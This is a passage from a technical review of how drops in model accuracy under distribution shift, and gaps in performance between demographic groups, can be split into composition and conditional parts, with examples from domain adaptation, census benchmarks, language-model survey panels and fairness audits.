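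One of these methods is the domain-adversarial neural network (DANN). A neural network converts an image into a list of numbers, called learned features, and predicts the label from them. DANN trains on labeled old images and unlabeled new ones to learn features that predict land use but don't indicate whether an image is old or new. If it succeeds, the two populations have nearly the same feature distribution. Cai and colleagues split the drop in accuracy for both types of network, using each network's learned features as x.

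| Term, in points | Ordinary training | DANN |
|---|---|---|
| A-to-S | 2.82 | 0.25 |
| Conditional | −0.04 | 5.29 |
| S-to-B | 4.62 | 1.49 |
| Gap | 7.40 | 7.03 |

DANN reduced the sum of the two composition terms from 7.4 points to 1.7, as its designers intended. But the conditional term rose by 5.3 points, and DANN was no more accurate on the new images than ordinary training. The standard errors are 0.40 for the conditional terms and at most 0.15 for the others, so noise does not explain the changes in these terms.

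The larger conditional term comes from the features rather than from a change in the world, because both networks saw the same kinds of images with the same labels. Suppose that warehouses were rare before 2013 and common afterwards. Features that identify a warehouse then also help to tell which period an image comes from, so DANN tends to suppress them. Warehouses and other buildings end up with the same features, and the share of warehouses among them differs between the periods. Leaving the hidden trait out of Example 1 also turned a difference in composition into a conditional one.

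Cai and colleagues conclude that matching feature distributions, a common aim in domain adaptation, can be the wrong goal. Their evidence comes from one method tested on one set of images, and the experiment doesn't include a fix that performs better.

### How common each kind of shift is

When researchers choose the shifts in an experiment, the results cannot show which kind of shift developers usually face. *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) addressed this with WhyShift, a benchmark of five tabular datasets, three from the American census and two on taxi trips and road accidents. (This is a different group from the Liu and colleagues who wrote the tutorial on weighting. Namkoong is an author of both WhyShift and DISDE.) The researchers trained 22 kinds of model in more than 86,000 configurations, and applied DISDE to the best XGBoost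 model for each pair of populations.

The last column of the table shows how well a configuration's accuracy in A predicts its accuracy in B, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Task and move | Loss of accuracy, in points | Share due to the conditional term | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income, California to Puerto Rico | 10.3 | 89% | 0.19 |
| Mobility, Mississippi to Hawaii | 8.3 | 82% | 0.37 |
| Taxi trips, New York to Bogotá | 16.1 | 100% | 0.51 |
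| Public health insurance, Nebraska to Louisiana | 16.5 | 62% | 0.38 |
| Road accidents, California to Oregon | 21.6 | 60% | 0.04 |
| Public health insurance, 2010 to 2017 | 6.4 | 13% | 0.75 |
| Income, younger to older Californians | 11.2 | 0% | 0.84 |

In 87.2% of the pairs of populations where accuracy fell by more than 8 points, the conditional term accounted for over half of the loss. In 70.2% of them, it accounted for over 60%. The same paper's introduction puts the share of pairs with mainly conditional losses at 80%. Composition was so rarely the main cause that Liu and colleagues had to construct the example in the last row. They drew 80% of the training sample and 20% of the target sample from people aged 25 or under.

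Liu and colleagues conjecture that missing features are the cause. A census record omits much of what determines a person's income, and local economies and politics differ from state to state. An image, by contrast, usually contains nearly everything that determines its label. The ordinary satellite network, whose conditional term is about zero, fits this explanation. Their percentages describe large losses in a few tabular datasets, mostly after moves between distant places. A hospital that updates its own model every year might see a different mixture of shifts.

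Older benchmarks had given a milder impression. Liu and colleagues measured

relative regret = (error in B of the model trained on A) / (lowest error in B with the same kind of model) − 1

In five common comparisons between demographic groups, the relative regret was small, so a model trained on the largest group was already close to the best available for the smallest. Researchers had reported that, across models, accuracy in B rises almost linearly with accuracy in A. In WhyShift, this linear relationship holds fairly well in the two rows where composition dominates and poorly in the other five. The model with the best accuracy in A may therefore be a poor choice for B when the conditional term is large. Seven rows are too few to establish a finer pattern, though, and R² is higher for taxi trips, where the whole loss is conditional, than for road accidents, where 60% of it is.

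### Does acting on the split help?

All three census repairs raised accuracy, but Cai and colleagues report only one repair for each model, so their results do not show whether reweighting would also have helped in Maryland, or whether a new survey would have worked better than reweighting in the third experiment. They also knew the cause of each shift before they calculated the split. A stricter test would give two developers the same model, data and budget, show the split to only one of them, and compare the models they produce.

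Liu and colleagues came closer to such a test. They fit one model to A and another to B, weighting both samples to resemble S, and used a small decision tree to find the region of feature values where the two models' predictions differed most. For the income model moved from California to Puerto Rico, this region contained college-educated people in business and educational jobs. Using five kinds of model, they then compared 250 labeled cases from this region with 250 drawn at random from all of Puerto Rico. They concluded that collecting data from such a region can be useful, but called the case study a heuristic illustration rather than a rigorous analysis. Both options use 250 new labels, so the comparison tests where to collect data, not whether the split helps a developer choose between collecting data, reweighting and adding features.

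Estimating the conditional term requires labeled cases from B, which a developer could also use to retrain the model or choose among several candidates. Liu and colleagues found that even a small labeled sample from B "goes a long way" in choosing a model. The split is therefore worth doing only if it leads to a better decision than using those labels directly. This is most likely when there are enough labels to evaluate a model but too few to train one, which is the situation Cai and colleagues had in mind.

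### Sorting test results by kind of shift

The split can also help explain why one model beats another. In *Realistic Evaluation of TabPFN v2 in Open Environments*, Cheng, Jia and colleagues (2025) used it to study TabPFN v2, a pretrained network for tabular data. They applied DISDE to six WhyShift settings and classed the shift as mainly conditional in three and mainly composition in the other three. XGBoost was more accurate than TabPFN v2 after both kinds of shift, but its lead was smaller when composition dominated.

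TabPFN v2 was slightly ahead on new cases from the training populations, by an average of about 0.5 points in the conditional settings and 0.3 in the composition settings, so its deficit came from the move to the new population. Cheng and colleagues conclude that TabPFN v2 suits small datasets with covariate shift and balanced classes, and that tree-based models are still the better general choice.

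Six settings are a small basis for conclusions about kinds of shift, and they are not all independent. Two of the composition settings use the same income data, and young people make up 80% of the training sample in one and 90% in the other. In one of the conditional settings, the move from Nebraska to Louisiana, WhyShift attributes 38% of the loss to composition.

### Limits on the error without new labels

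Developers often have to decide whether to use a model in B before anybody has labeled cases there. Mishra and Liu (2025), in *ODD*, calculate a ceiling on the model's error in B from its error in A and unlabeled cases from B. They build on a method that Rosenfeld and Garg published in 2023, which trains a second model, called a critic, to agree with the first model on A and disagree with it as much as possible on B. The critic represents a pessimistic guess at the true labels. If the truth is no worse than this guess, then

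error in B ≤ error in A + (disagreement in B − disagreement in A) + sampling allowance

With 5,000 cases from each population and 95% confidence, the sampling allowance is about 0.04.

Where the populations overlap, the critic's two goals conflict. If the critic in Example 2 can choose freely at each level, its best choice is to disagree with the model about everyone at levels 3 and 4, who make up 80% of B and 20% of A. Leaving aside the sampling allowance, the ceiling is then 0.10 + 0.80 − 0.20 = 0.70. This is needlessly pessimistic because it assumes the model is always wrong about B at level 3, where A has plenty of labeled cases and the model is right about 80% of them.

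ODD counts disagreement only outside the overlap. If levels 2 and 3 form the overlap, the critic can gain only from level 4, and the ceiling falls to 0.10 + 0.40 = 0.50, which is still above B's actual error rate of 0.29. In practice, ODD uses a group classifier to weight each case from B by its estimated probability of coming from B, instead of drawing a sharp boundary around the overlap. On several real datasets, Mishra and Liu's ceilings were lower than the earlier method's and remained reliable.

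The calculation assumes that the same rule determines the labels in both populations, and that errors in the overlap add no more to B's error rate than to A's. Example 2 violates the second assumption, because levels 2 and 3 add 0.13 to B's error rate and 0.08 to A's. The ceiling still holds there because it allows for the model being wrong about everyone at level 4. But if the model were wrong about 90% of B at every level, B's error rate would be 0.90, and a developer couldn't detect this from unlabeled data. The WhyShift results suggest that conditional shifts are common when a model for tabular data fails badly, so a developer needs some labels from B to check the first assumption.

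### Predicting the conditional shift from the composition shift

In *Beyond Reweighting*, Jin, Egami and Rothenhäusler (2024) ask whether the size of the conditional shift can be predicted from the difference in features, instead of assuming the shift is zero. The difference in features can be measured without outcomes from B. Their data come from two projects in which many laboratories repeated the same psychology experiments, for a total of 680 studies at 65 sites, testing 25 hypotheses. Because the laboratories followed the same procedures and measured the same outcomes, differences between sites are easier to interpret than in most data.

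For each pair of sites, they treat one as A and the other as B, and split the difference between the two experimental effects with A as the reference. They then measure both shifts on a standardized scale:

composition measure = √(average over the features of (mean in B − mean in A)² / variance in A)

conditional measure = |conditional term| / standard deviation, in A, of what the features leave unexplained

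For most pairs of sites, the conditional measure was smaller than the composition measure. Both measures tended to be larger between an American site and a foreign one than between two American sites.

This seems to contradict WhyShift because the two studies measure different things. Suppose an outcome has a standard deviation of 1 and the features explain 4% of its variance. The explained part then has a standard deviation of 0.2, and the unexplained part has a standard deviation of about 0.98. If each part shifts by 0.1 of its own standard deviation, the composition term is 0.02 and the conditional term is about 0.098, roughly five times as large, even though the two shifts are equally strong on the standardized scale. Jin and colleagues also found that adjusting for features did not reliably bring one site's result closer to another's. They cite a study of welfare-to-work programs in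 which differences in features explained less than 10% of the differences between sites.

The standardized bound yields a practical interval for the result at a new site:

adjusted estimate ± composition measure × unexplained standard deviation

The adjusted estimate is the result from A after correcting for the features of B. The 95% intervals reached 95% coverage for most hypotheses. Intervals that assumed no shift, or only a shift in features, contained the new result too rarely, and intervals based on the worst possible conditional shift were much wider.

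Jin and colleagues explain the pattern with a model of random shifts, in which B differs from A through many small, independent changes in how common each kind of person is, with no direction favored. Every standardized average then tends to move by a similar amount. The conditional part moves somewhat less because the experimenters assign treatments the same way at every site, so some of the variation in outcomes cannot shift.

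They limit the conclusion to populations that differ in this accidental way. This excludes a study of students followed by one of middle-aged people, as well as the age-biased census samples, where deliberately changing the ages produced a conditional term near zero. A bound based on the difference in age could hold there and still be far too wide to be useful.

### Language models in place of survey respondents

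For synthetic panels that stand in for real respondents, Tigre and Souto call a composition shift "wrong WHO", because the panel represents the wrong people. They call a conditional shift "wrong WHAT", because the panel represents the right people but gives the wrong answers for them.

In a 2016 American election survey, 2,286 respondents rated the two main parties on a scale from 0 to 100, and the language model Falcon-40B produced ratings for the same demographic profiles. The two groups therefore had the same demographics, and the gap between them came from the model's wrong answers. The model rated the Democratic Party 18.7 points too low when answering as Democrats and 3.0 points too high when answering as Republicans. The bound from the psychology experiments would have implied almost no conditional shift here, but Tigre and Souto warn that it may not apply to language models, because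 training can give a model systematic patterns of response.

Tigre and Souto then chose target populations that differed from the panel. For young Democrats, the panel's average rating of the Democratic Party was 33.1 points off, and reweighting the panel reduced the error to 21.6. For older Republicans' ratings of the Republican Party, reweighting reduced the error from 28.8 to 14.5. They attribute 34.8% and 49.5% of these errors to composition, but these are almost exactly the shares that reweighting removed, so the percentages restate its effect and are not separate evidence for it.

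The size of the error depends on the question. GPT-4.1-mini, a commercial model, imitated 2,058 Americans after receiving hundreds of each person's earlier answers. The imitations would have bought 43.1% of the grocery products on offer, and the people 44.1%. The correlation between human and synthetic answers was 0.86 for these purchases but only about 0.39 for the conjunction fallacy (judging two things together to be more likely than one of them alone). A good result on purchases therefore does not justify using the same imitations to study errors of reasoning.

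To correct wrong answers with human ones, Tigre and Souto adapt an established estimator for surveys in which some of the people invited do not reply:

estimate = average over everyone invited of {predicted answer + (reply / reply probability) × (actual answer − predicted answer)}

Here reply is 1 for people who answered and 0 for the others, so the correction uses only real answers. One model predicts the answers, using the language model's answer as one input, and another predicts who replies. The company needs a complete list of the people it invited, and must assume that replying depends only on what it has recorded about them. Tigre and Souto tested the estimator in simulations, with 2,000 runs for each combination of settings in the first four rows and 1,000 for each in the last.

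| Simulated condition | Size of the bias | Coverage of 95% intervals |
|---|---|---|
| Both models correct | below 0.001 | 95% to 96% |
| Only the reply model correct | 0.003 to 0.030 | over 99% |
| Only the answer model correct | below 0.001 | 88% to 94% |
| Both models wrong | 0.06 to 0.27 | 0.1% to 81% |
| Replying depends on the answer itself | 0.23 | 0% to 0.2% |

One correct model is enough to keep the bias small, but not to make the intervals reliable. Even two correct models do not help if people's answers influence whether they reply.

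In the masking tests, Tigre and Souto took the election survey and the consumer data, where they knew every human answer, hid some of the answers, and tried to recover the full average. When the chance of hiding an answer depended only on recorded information, the bias was at most 0.03 points on the 100-point scale, and the intervals covered the true value about 95% to 97% of the time. When that chance depended on the answer itself, the bias was 5.3 and 5.7 points for the two party ratings and 1.8 percentage points for the purchase rate, and the intervals covered the true value at most 4.2% of the time. The procedure withheld 99 of 12,000 estimates because at least one person's estimated probability of replying was below 0.001.

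These tests support the correction more than the diagnosis. The estimator does not use the split, and in the simulations it worked for both wrong people and wrong answers. Neither dataset records who was invited or who refused, so the tests do not show that the assumption about replies holds in a real survey. They also do not validate the cutoffs that Tigre and Souto suggest for trusting or abandoning a panel, which the two describe as working defaults. One such cutoff is to abandon a panel when the effective sample size after reweighting is below 1% of the panel.

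An earlier version of Tigre and Souto's correction seemed to work, even though the term meant to correct wrong answers canceled out of the formula for every person. The results looked good because the estimate mostly followed the average of the human answers. Tigre and Souto have withdrawn that version, and they do not claim that the new one is always more precise than a well-designed survey of people alone.

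## Performance gaps between demographic groups in fairness audits

A fairness auditor usually starts with a table of a model's error rates by race, sex or age. *Designing Disaggregated Evaluations of AI Systems* (Barocas, Guo and colleagues, 2021) uses the term "disaggregated evaluation" for assessing and reporting performance separately by group. If a test set contains 90 cases from one group and 10 from another, a model that is right about everyone in the larger group and wrong about everyone in the smaller one has an overall accuracy of 90%. The failure is visible only when accuracy is reported for each group.

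Such tables have changed products. The Gender Shades study tested three commercial programs that guess a person's gender from a photograph. The programs made more errors on darker-skinned women than on women overall or on darker-skinned people overall. Follow-up work found that the companies had acted on the results.

The gap between groups reported in a fairness audit is a raw gap, so it can include both composition and conditional terms. In 2019 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology found that face-recognition systems failed to match two photographs of the same person more often for Asian people than for Black or white people. The institute noted that the time between the two photographs also differed between the groups, which may explain the result.

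Testers can sometimes design a test to remove such a difference. In a study of five speech-recognition systems, Black and white speakers read the same words, so the much higher error rates for Black speakers probably came from how the systems processed sound. But holding a factor constant can also hide a gap. Barocas and colleagues point out that poor lighting harms face detection more for people with darker skin, so a test in good light would miss the problem.

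### Why the best possible predictor performs unequally

Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, argue that equal performance is an unreliable measure of fairness even with plenty of representative data and an excellent model. They focus on Bayes-optimal models, which output the true probability of the outcome given the inputs. Only recording more features could improve such a model. It still makes more mistakes about people whose outcomes are harder to predict, and groups with different features usually contain different shares of these people.

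In Example 3, an invented case, a model predicts an illness from one feature with two levels. In both groups, 20% of people at the low level and 60% at the high level are ill. The best prediction is "well" at the low level, which is wrong 20% of the time, and "ill" at the high level, which is wrong 40% of the time.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Share at the high level | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| Share who are ill | 0.30 | 0.50 |
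| Error rate | 0.25 | 0.35 |
| False positive rate (share of well people that the model calls ill) | 0.14 | 0.60 |
| Sensitivity (share of ill people that the model calls ill) | 0.50 | 0.90 |

The gap in error rates is 0.10, and all of it comes from the difference in how the feature is distributed in the two groups. The false positive rate is about four times as high in B as in A, although the model makes the same prediction for everyone with the same feature value and no other model could use this feature better.

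Economists found the same problem in studies of human decisions and call it infra-marginality. If minority borrowers repay their loans more often than white borrowers, the bank may be holding them to a stricter standard. But repayment rates can also differ under a single standard, because they average over everyone above the bank's threshold and some groups have more borrowers far above it. In *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination*, Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel (2016) developed a test that estimates thresholds and risk distributions together. They applied it to 4.5 million police stops in North Carolina and found that comparing success rates alone can mislead in practice.

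### Which control removes the gap

An auditor who suspects that a gap comes from the groups' composition can choose a control variable, give the groups the same distribution of it, and compare performance again. The right variable depends on how the groups differ. Pfohl and colleagues describe four basic settings, two in which the features cause the outcome and two in which the outcome causes the features.

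| Setting | Direction of cause | Differs between groups | Same in both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | Features cause outcome | Distribution of features | Outcome given features |
| Outcome shift | Features cause outcome | Outcome given features | Distribution of features |
| Label shift | Outcome causes features | How common the outcome is | Features given outcome |
| Presentation shift | Outcome causes features | Features given outcome | How common the outcome is |

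If a disease causes the same symptoms in everyone but is more common in one group, the difference between groups is label shift. If it is equally common in men and women but causes different symptoms in each, the difference is presentation shift. Both differences can occur together, in either causal direction, which gives a mixed shift.

The next table lists the control variables that are guaranteed to remove the gap for any performance measure that depends only on the score and the true outcome. The score is the model's estimated probability of the outcome. A group-blind model uses only the features, while a group-aware model also uses group membership. "Best" means Bayes-optimal for the model's inputs.

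| Setting | Model | Features | True outcome | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | Best, group-blind or group-aware | Yes | No | Yes |
| Covariate shift | Imperfect, group-blind | Yes | No | No |
| Label shift | Any group-blind | No | Yes | No |
| Label shift | Best group-aware | No | No | Yes |
| Outcome, presentation or mixed shift | Any group-blind | No | No | No |
| Outcome, presentation or mixed shift | Best group-aware | No | No | Yes |
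| Any of these | Imperfect, group-aware | No | No | No |

Example 3 is covariate shift, so equalizing the feature across the groups removes the gap, but equalizing the true outcome does not. The model detects 90% of ill people in B and 50% in A, because most ill people in B are at the high level of the feature, while half of those in A are at the low level.

Label shift reverses this. Suppose an illness affects 20% of group A and 50% of group B, and in both groups 90% of ill people and 30% of well people have a certain symptom. A model that classifies everyone with the symptom as ill, and everyone else as well, has an error rate of 0.26 in A and 0.20 in B. Its sensitivity is 0.90 and its false positive rate is 0.30 in both groups, so the gap comes only from how common the illness is. Controlling for the symptom would not remove the gap, because 43% of people with the symptom are ill in A,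 compared with 75% in B.

A developer can make this model more accurate by adding each person's group as an input. Most people in A who have the symptom are well, so the most accurate group-aware model predicts that everyone in A is well. Its error rate is 0.20 in both groups. But it detects 90% of the ill people in B and none in A, a gap that an auditor who compares only error rates would miss.

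Controlling for the score works in every setting if the model is the best group-aware one. With such a model, 30% of the people with a score of 0.3 have the outcome in each group. This test checks whether a score means the same thing in each group, a property Pfohl and colleagues call sufficiency. It does not explain why one group has higher scores.

Controlling for estimated risk also limits the harm from a badly chosen list of features. Jung and Corbett-Davies (2018), in *Omitted and Included Variable Bias in Tests for Disparate Impact*, warn that irrelevant controls, like missing ones, can skew an estimated disparity. In their method for human decisions, the analyst uses all the recorded features to estimate how useful each decision would be, compares the groups while controlling only for that estimate, and checks how far unrecorded features could change the result. Traditional tests gave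 misleading results on records of 2.2 million police stops of pedestrians in New York City.

### Comparing one group with the whole population

DISDE's shared distribution compares two groups directly. Pfohl and colleagues instead compare each group with the whole population after weighting the population to resemble that group. For group B, every case in the data, including B's own members, gets the weight e(v), the probability that a case with value v of the control variable belongs to B. If y is the model's performance on a case, then

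M_B = Σ e(v) y / Σ e(v), summed over all cases

T_B = mean of B − M_B

If performance at a given v is the same in every group, T_B is zero. A T_B that differs reliably from zero is therefore evidence that the control variable does not explain the whole gap. A T_B near zero is weaker evidence that it does, as with the conditional term on S.

With two groups and the features as the control, the population's mean outcome at x is e(x) R_B(x) + [1 − e(x)] R_A(x). Subtracting this from each group's own mean at x gives

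T_B = Σ p_B(x) [1 − e(x)] [R_B(x) − R_A(x)]

T_A = −Σ p_A(x) e(x) [R_B(x) − R_A(x)]

The difference T_B − T_A equals Neumark's unexplained part. In Example 1 with equal groups, T_B is 0.042 and T_A is −0.042, so the difference is 0.084. The conditional term on S is 0.10.

Each T is small partly because the comparison population includes the group itself, so it depends on the groups' sizes. If A supplied 900 of the 1,000 cases in Example 1, T_B would be 0.111 and T_A would be −0.012, but the error rates would not change and the conditional term on S would still be 0.10. These T values therefore do not show that unequal treatment affects B nine times as strongly as A.

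Comparing each group with the whole population is more convenient when there are many groups. With six groups, it takes six comparisons, whereas comparing every pair directly takes 15. The weights in the population comparison also stay between 0 and 1, unlike inverse-probability weights.

### Simulations and census data

Pfohl and colleagues tested these predictions on simulated data with two groups, one feature and a yes-or-no outcome. In each setting they trained boosted decision trees on 50,000 cases and evaluated them on another 20,000. Controlling for the feature removed the gap in average loss only under covariate shift or when the feature almost separated the groups. Controlling for the true outcome removed it only under label shift with a group-blind model, and controlling for the score removed it when the scores had the same meaning in both groups. They also reweighted the simulated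 groups to Cai and colleagues' shared distribution and reached largely similar conclusions.

They then used Californian census records from 2013 to 2018, divided into six racial and ethnic groups. One model predicted whether a working adult earned more than $50,000 a year. The other predicted whether a person aged 65 or under with an income below $30,000 had public health insurance. About 50% of white working adults earned more than $50,000, compared with 20% of Hispanic working adults. In the low-income group, about 51% of Black people and 29% of Asian people had public insurance.

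Differences in features explained more of the performance gap between groups for income predictions than for insurance predictions. Adding race and ethnicity to the model's inputs improved the insurance predictions for nearly every group but changed the income predictions only slightly. So among people with the same recorded features, the chance of having public insurance seems to vary more between groups than the chance of having a high income.

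These data are not enough to determine the reason for the difference in insurance, because nobody knows the true causal graph behind the records and a hidden feature could produce the difference. The researchers also did not use the census's sampling weights, so the results may not represent California.

One result for income points to a problem with the model rather than the population. The model's scores had a different meaning for the smallest group, 8,910 people from several Indigenous and Pacific Islander populations. Adding group membership as an input did not correct this, but training a separate model for each group did. Pfohl and colleagues suggest that the shared model may have fitted this group poorly because the group was so small.

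### When a controlled comparison misleads

A bad model can pass a test that controls for features. Suppose the model in Example 3 predicts that everyone is well. In both groups, it is wrong about 20% of people at the low level and 60% at the high level. The error rates are 0.30 in A and 0.50 in B, and because the feature explains the whole gap of 0.20, both T_A and T_B are zero. Yet the best model has a gap of 0.10, so half of the 0.20 gap comes from bad predictions that a developer could fix. Pfohl and colleagues warn that their statistic cannot separate errors caused by poor fit from errors that remain with the best model.

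Controlling for the score has a similar weakness. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2018) describes a hypothetical bank that wants to refuse loans to Black applicants and bases its risk scores only on postcode, ignoring income and credit history. If Black and white applicants in the same postcode default equally often, a given score indicates the same risk for both races. But the bank can still use the scores to refuse creditworthy Black applicants who live in postcodes with high default rates.

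When groups are nearly separable, a small T_B can be falsely reassuring in a different way. In Example 2, only B has members at level 4, so B's members there are compared with themselves and contribute nothing to T_B, however badly the model treats them. With equal groups, T_B is 0.013, while the conditional term on S is 0.05. If the groups had no features in common, T_B would be zero for any model. The features would then reveal the group, so a group-blind model would work like a group-aware one, and the data would look like covariate shift whatever process produced them.

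Selection bias can invalidate every version of the comparison. One of Pfohl and colleagues' simulations keeps 80% of the people without the outcome, but only 50% of those with it in one group and 25% in the other. If people with certain features have a true risk of 50% in both groups, their risk in the selected data is 38% in the first group and 24% in the second. A model trained on these data would underestimate the risk in both groups, especially the second, but its predictions would look accurate in an audit on the same data.

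The damage from selection depends on what drives it. If selection depends only on features and group membership, the best group-aware model remains correct for the full population. If it depends only on the outcome, the scores are wrong, but a given score still has the same meaning in each group. If it depends on the outcome together with features or group membership, a given score may not even have the same meaning in each group. An auditor therefore needs to know how cases entered the data, which can't be learned from the data alone.

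### An identity that links scores and outcomes

Auditors who control for the score check whether people with the same score have the same chance of the outcome in both groups. Those who control for the true outcome check a different kind of fairness, which is whether people with the same outcome receive the same average score in both groups. In *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness*, Elzayn and Goldin (2026) call violations of the first condition miscalibration and violations of the second imbalance, and prove that the two have a fixed sum.

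The identity assumes a yes-or-no outcome and a score that is calibrated for the two groups taken together. Let p(y) be the share of people with outcome y, and q(y) the share of those people who belong to B. Define p(z) and q(z) in the same way for score z. Then

imbalance = Σ p(y) q(y) [1 − q(y)] × (mean score in B − mean score in A, at outcome y)

miscalibration = Σ p(z) q(z) [1 − q(z)] × (outcome rate in B − outcome rate in A, at score z)

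imbalance + miscalibration = mean squared error × [q(1) − q(0)]

The factor q(1 − q) is the overlap weight, computed from the outcome or the score instead of the features. The last bracket is B's share of the people with the outcome minus its share of the people without it.

In Example 3 with equal groups, the scores are 0.2 and 0.6 and miscalibration is zero. Ill people have a mean score of 0.40 in A and 0.56 in B, and well people have 0.26 and 0.44. Weighting the difference between A and B by 0.094 for the ill and 0.146 for the well gives an imbalance of 0.015 + 0.027 = 0.042. On the right-hand side, the mean squared error is 0.20 and the bracket is 0.625 − 0.417 = 0.208, and their product is also 0.042.

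If the outcome is more common in one group and the score is imperfect, the right-hand side is not zero, so imbalance and miscalibration cannot both be zero, an impossibility result from 2016. A developer who changes the model without changing its accuracy can reduce one violation only by increasing the other. Better predictions reduce the total of the two.

Elzayn and Goldin checked this on records from COMPAS, a program that scores how likely a criminal defendant is to reoffend. As they gave their models more features, the mean squared error and the total fell together, as the identity implies. Existing fairness methods tended to reduce one violation while increasing another, and they also increased the total because they made the model less accurate.

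A model with a smaller total is not necessarily fairer. A disparity gets the most weight where both groups are common. If B makes up 2% of the people at some score, a disparity there gets about one thirteenth of the weight per person that it would get if B made up half. Disparities in opposite directions also offset each other. Elzayn and Goldin describe the identity as a constraint on what a developer can achieve, and do not claim that such offsets are ethically acceptable. The link to accuracy also weakens for outcomes with more than two values, where a more accurate model can have a larger total.

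### Giving one group the other's features

A disparity need not shrink if the group that fares worse acquires the features of the other. Wang, Ustun and Calmon (2019) gave an early counterexample in *Repairing without Retraining*. Their model uses two yes-or-no features and predicts the outcome for everyone in either group who has the second, even though that feature makes the outcome more likely in group A and less likely in group B.

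The false positive rate is about 21% in A and 46% in B, a gap of 25.1 percentage points. Half of A has the second feature, but only a fifth of B does. Reweighting B to match A's mix of features therefore gives more weight to the members of B affected by the model's mistake, and the gap rises to 43.6 points. The original gap was smaller because the two groups differed in their features.

Wang and colleagues searched instead for the feature distribution in B that minimizes the disparity, which they called a counterfactual distribution. In this example, the gap disappears when only 9% of B have the second feature. They also proved that if no feature distribution can remove a disparity of this kind, the relation between features and outcome must differ between the groups.

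They used such distributions to adjust models that a hospital or bank has bought and cannot retrain. A program randomly alters the recorded features of people in the disadvantaged group before the model sees them. In a standard dataset on incomes, the original model missed 64% of high-earning women and 48% of high-earning men. After the adjustment, it missed 48% of high-earning women. The AUC for women, which is the chance that the model ranks a random high-earning woman above a random low-earning woman, fell only from 0.895 to 0.880. Another adjustment, which aimed to equalize the shares of men and women predicted to be high earners, reduced the AUC for women to 0.758.

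A counterfactual distribution gives the inputs that would make this model's results equal for the two groups, whereas S is a single feature distribution used to compare both groups. Equalizing features can therefore be the right way to measure a conditional difference even if it is a bad way to reduce a disparity.

### Does a gap explained by composition call for action?

Corbett-Davies and Goel argue that a performance gap between groups is not a defect in the model. They consider a judge who decides whether to detain defendants before trial. If society would accept detaining four people to prevent one violent crime, the judge should detain everyone whose risk is at least 25%. This rule holds all defendants to the same standard, but when groups have different distributions of risk, their error rates will usually still differ. Making the rates equal means treating equally risky people differently.

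In data from Broward County, Florida, police rearrested 21% of Black defendants and 12% of white defendants for violent offenses. Black defendants had a much higher false positive rate, but the predictions ranked defendants by risk about equally well within each group, with an AUC of 0.76 for Black defendants and 0.75 for white defendants. Corbett-Davies and Goel calculate that equalizing false positive rates would require a detention threshold of 17% risk for white defendants and 31% for Black defendants. Judges would then detain some white defendants whose risk did not justify it and release some Black defendants whose risk did. If most victims of violent crime know the offender, much of the harm from those releases would fall on Black communities.

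A developer could also equalize the false positive rates by making the predictions for Black defendants worse, until their AUC falls to 0.57, barely better than guessing. The rates would look fairer, but the Black defendants in jail would no longer be the riskiest ones.

Corbett-Davies and Goel accept that past discrimination contributed to the difference in rearrest rates and that policymakers may try to reduce it, but they object to calling an algorithm unfair for accurately identifying the difference. Their argument depends on the data measuring what matters, and they acknowledge that police arrest Black and white people at different rates for the same minor offenses. They prefer to predict arrests for violence because they expect less of this bias in those arrests.

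The best argument for action starts from the fact that developers choose the features. *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?* (2018) divides the difference in loss between two groups into differences in noise, bias and variance. Noise is the loss that remains with the best predictor for the recorded features. Bias is the extra loss when a model's typical prediction differs from that predictor's, and variance is the loss from predictions that change with the training sample. A difference in noise can remain even with unlimited training examples. Without new information, a developer can remove it only by making predictions worse than they need to be.

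New information can remove the gap without that drawback. Suppose a medical test divides the people at the high level of Example 3, in both groups, into two halves with risks of 95% and 25%. The best model's error rate at that level then falls from 0.40 to 0.15. B's overall error rate falls from 0.35 to 0.16 and A's from 0.25 to 0.19, so B's is now lower. The original gap was entirely due to composition, but it existed largely because the test wasn't offered.

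A gap can also be real for the people it affects even when another feature explains it. Barocas and colleagues describe a face-recognition system that performs badly on certain hairstyles that are more common in one gender. Recording hairstyle helps a developer find the cause, but Barocas and colleagues still consider it reasonable to attribute the gap to gender, because the link between gender and hairstyle is not an accident of the sample.

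*Beyond Sensitive Attributes, ML Fairness Should Quantify Structural Injustice via Social Determinants* (2025) models college admissions so that, among applicants from equally affluent regions, academic preparation does not depend on race. A split that included region would therefore attribute the whole racial gap in preparation to composition. But the paper measures structural injustice by the difference in preparation between rich and poor regions. It also finds that interventions aimed at race can conflict with progress against that injustice, so its argument supports acting on regional inequality more than equalizing a model's results by race.

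Some philosophers would adjust the results directly. *Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias* argues that in certain cases where groups have different rates of the outcome, developers should in principle be allowed to equalize false positive and false negative rates, even if the same score then means different things for different groups. The argument draws on what people believe about discrimination in hiring. Its author is confident that the standards for algorithms should match those beliefs, but less sure how to achieve this.

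The two sides agree about many practical cases. Corbett-Davies and Goel warn against scores that leave out useful information about individuals, so they too have reason to want the medical test in Example 3. Neither side has a reason to leave a badly fitted model uncorrected just because its errors depend only on features.

They disagree when the developer has already used every helpful feature and the groups still have different error rates. In that case, the consequences of an error matter more than the size of the composition term. A clinic might accept more false alarms in group A to find more of the group's ill members, if a false alarm leads only to a harmless second test. In the bail example, the same kind of adjustment would mean jailing people the judge would otherwise release.
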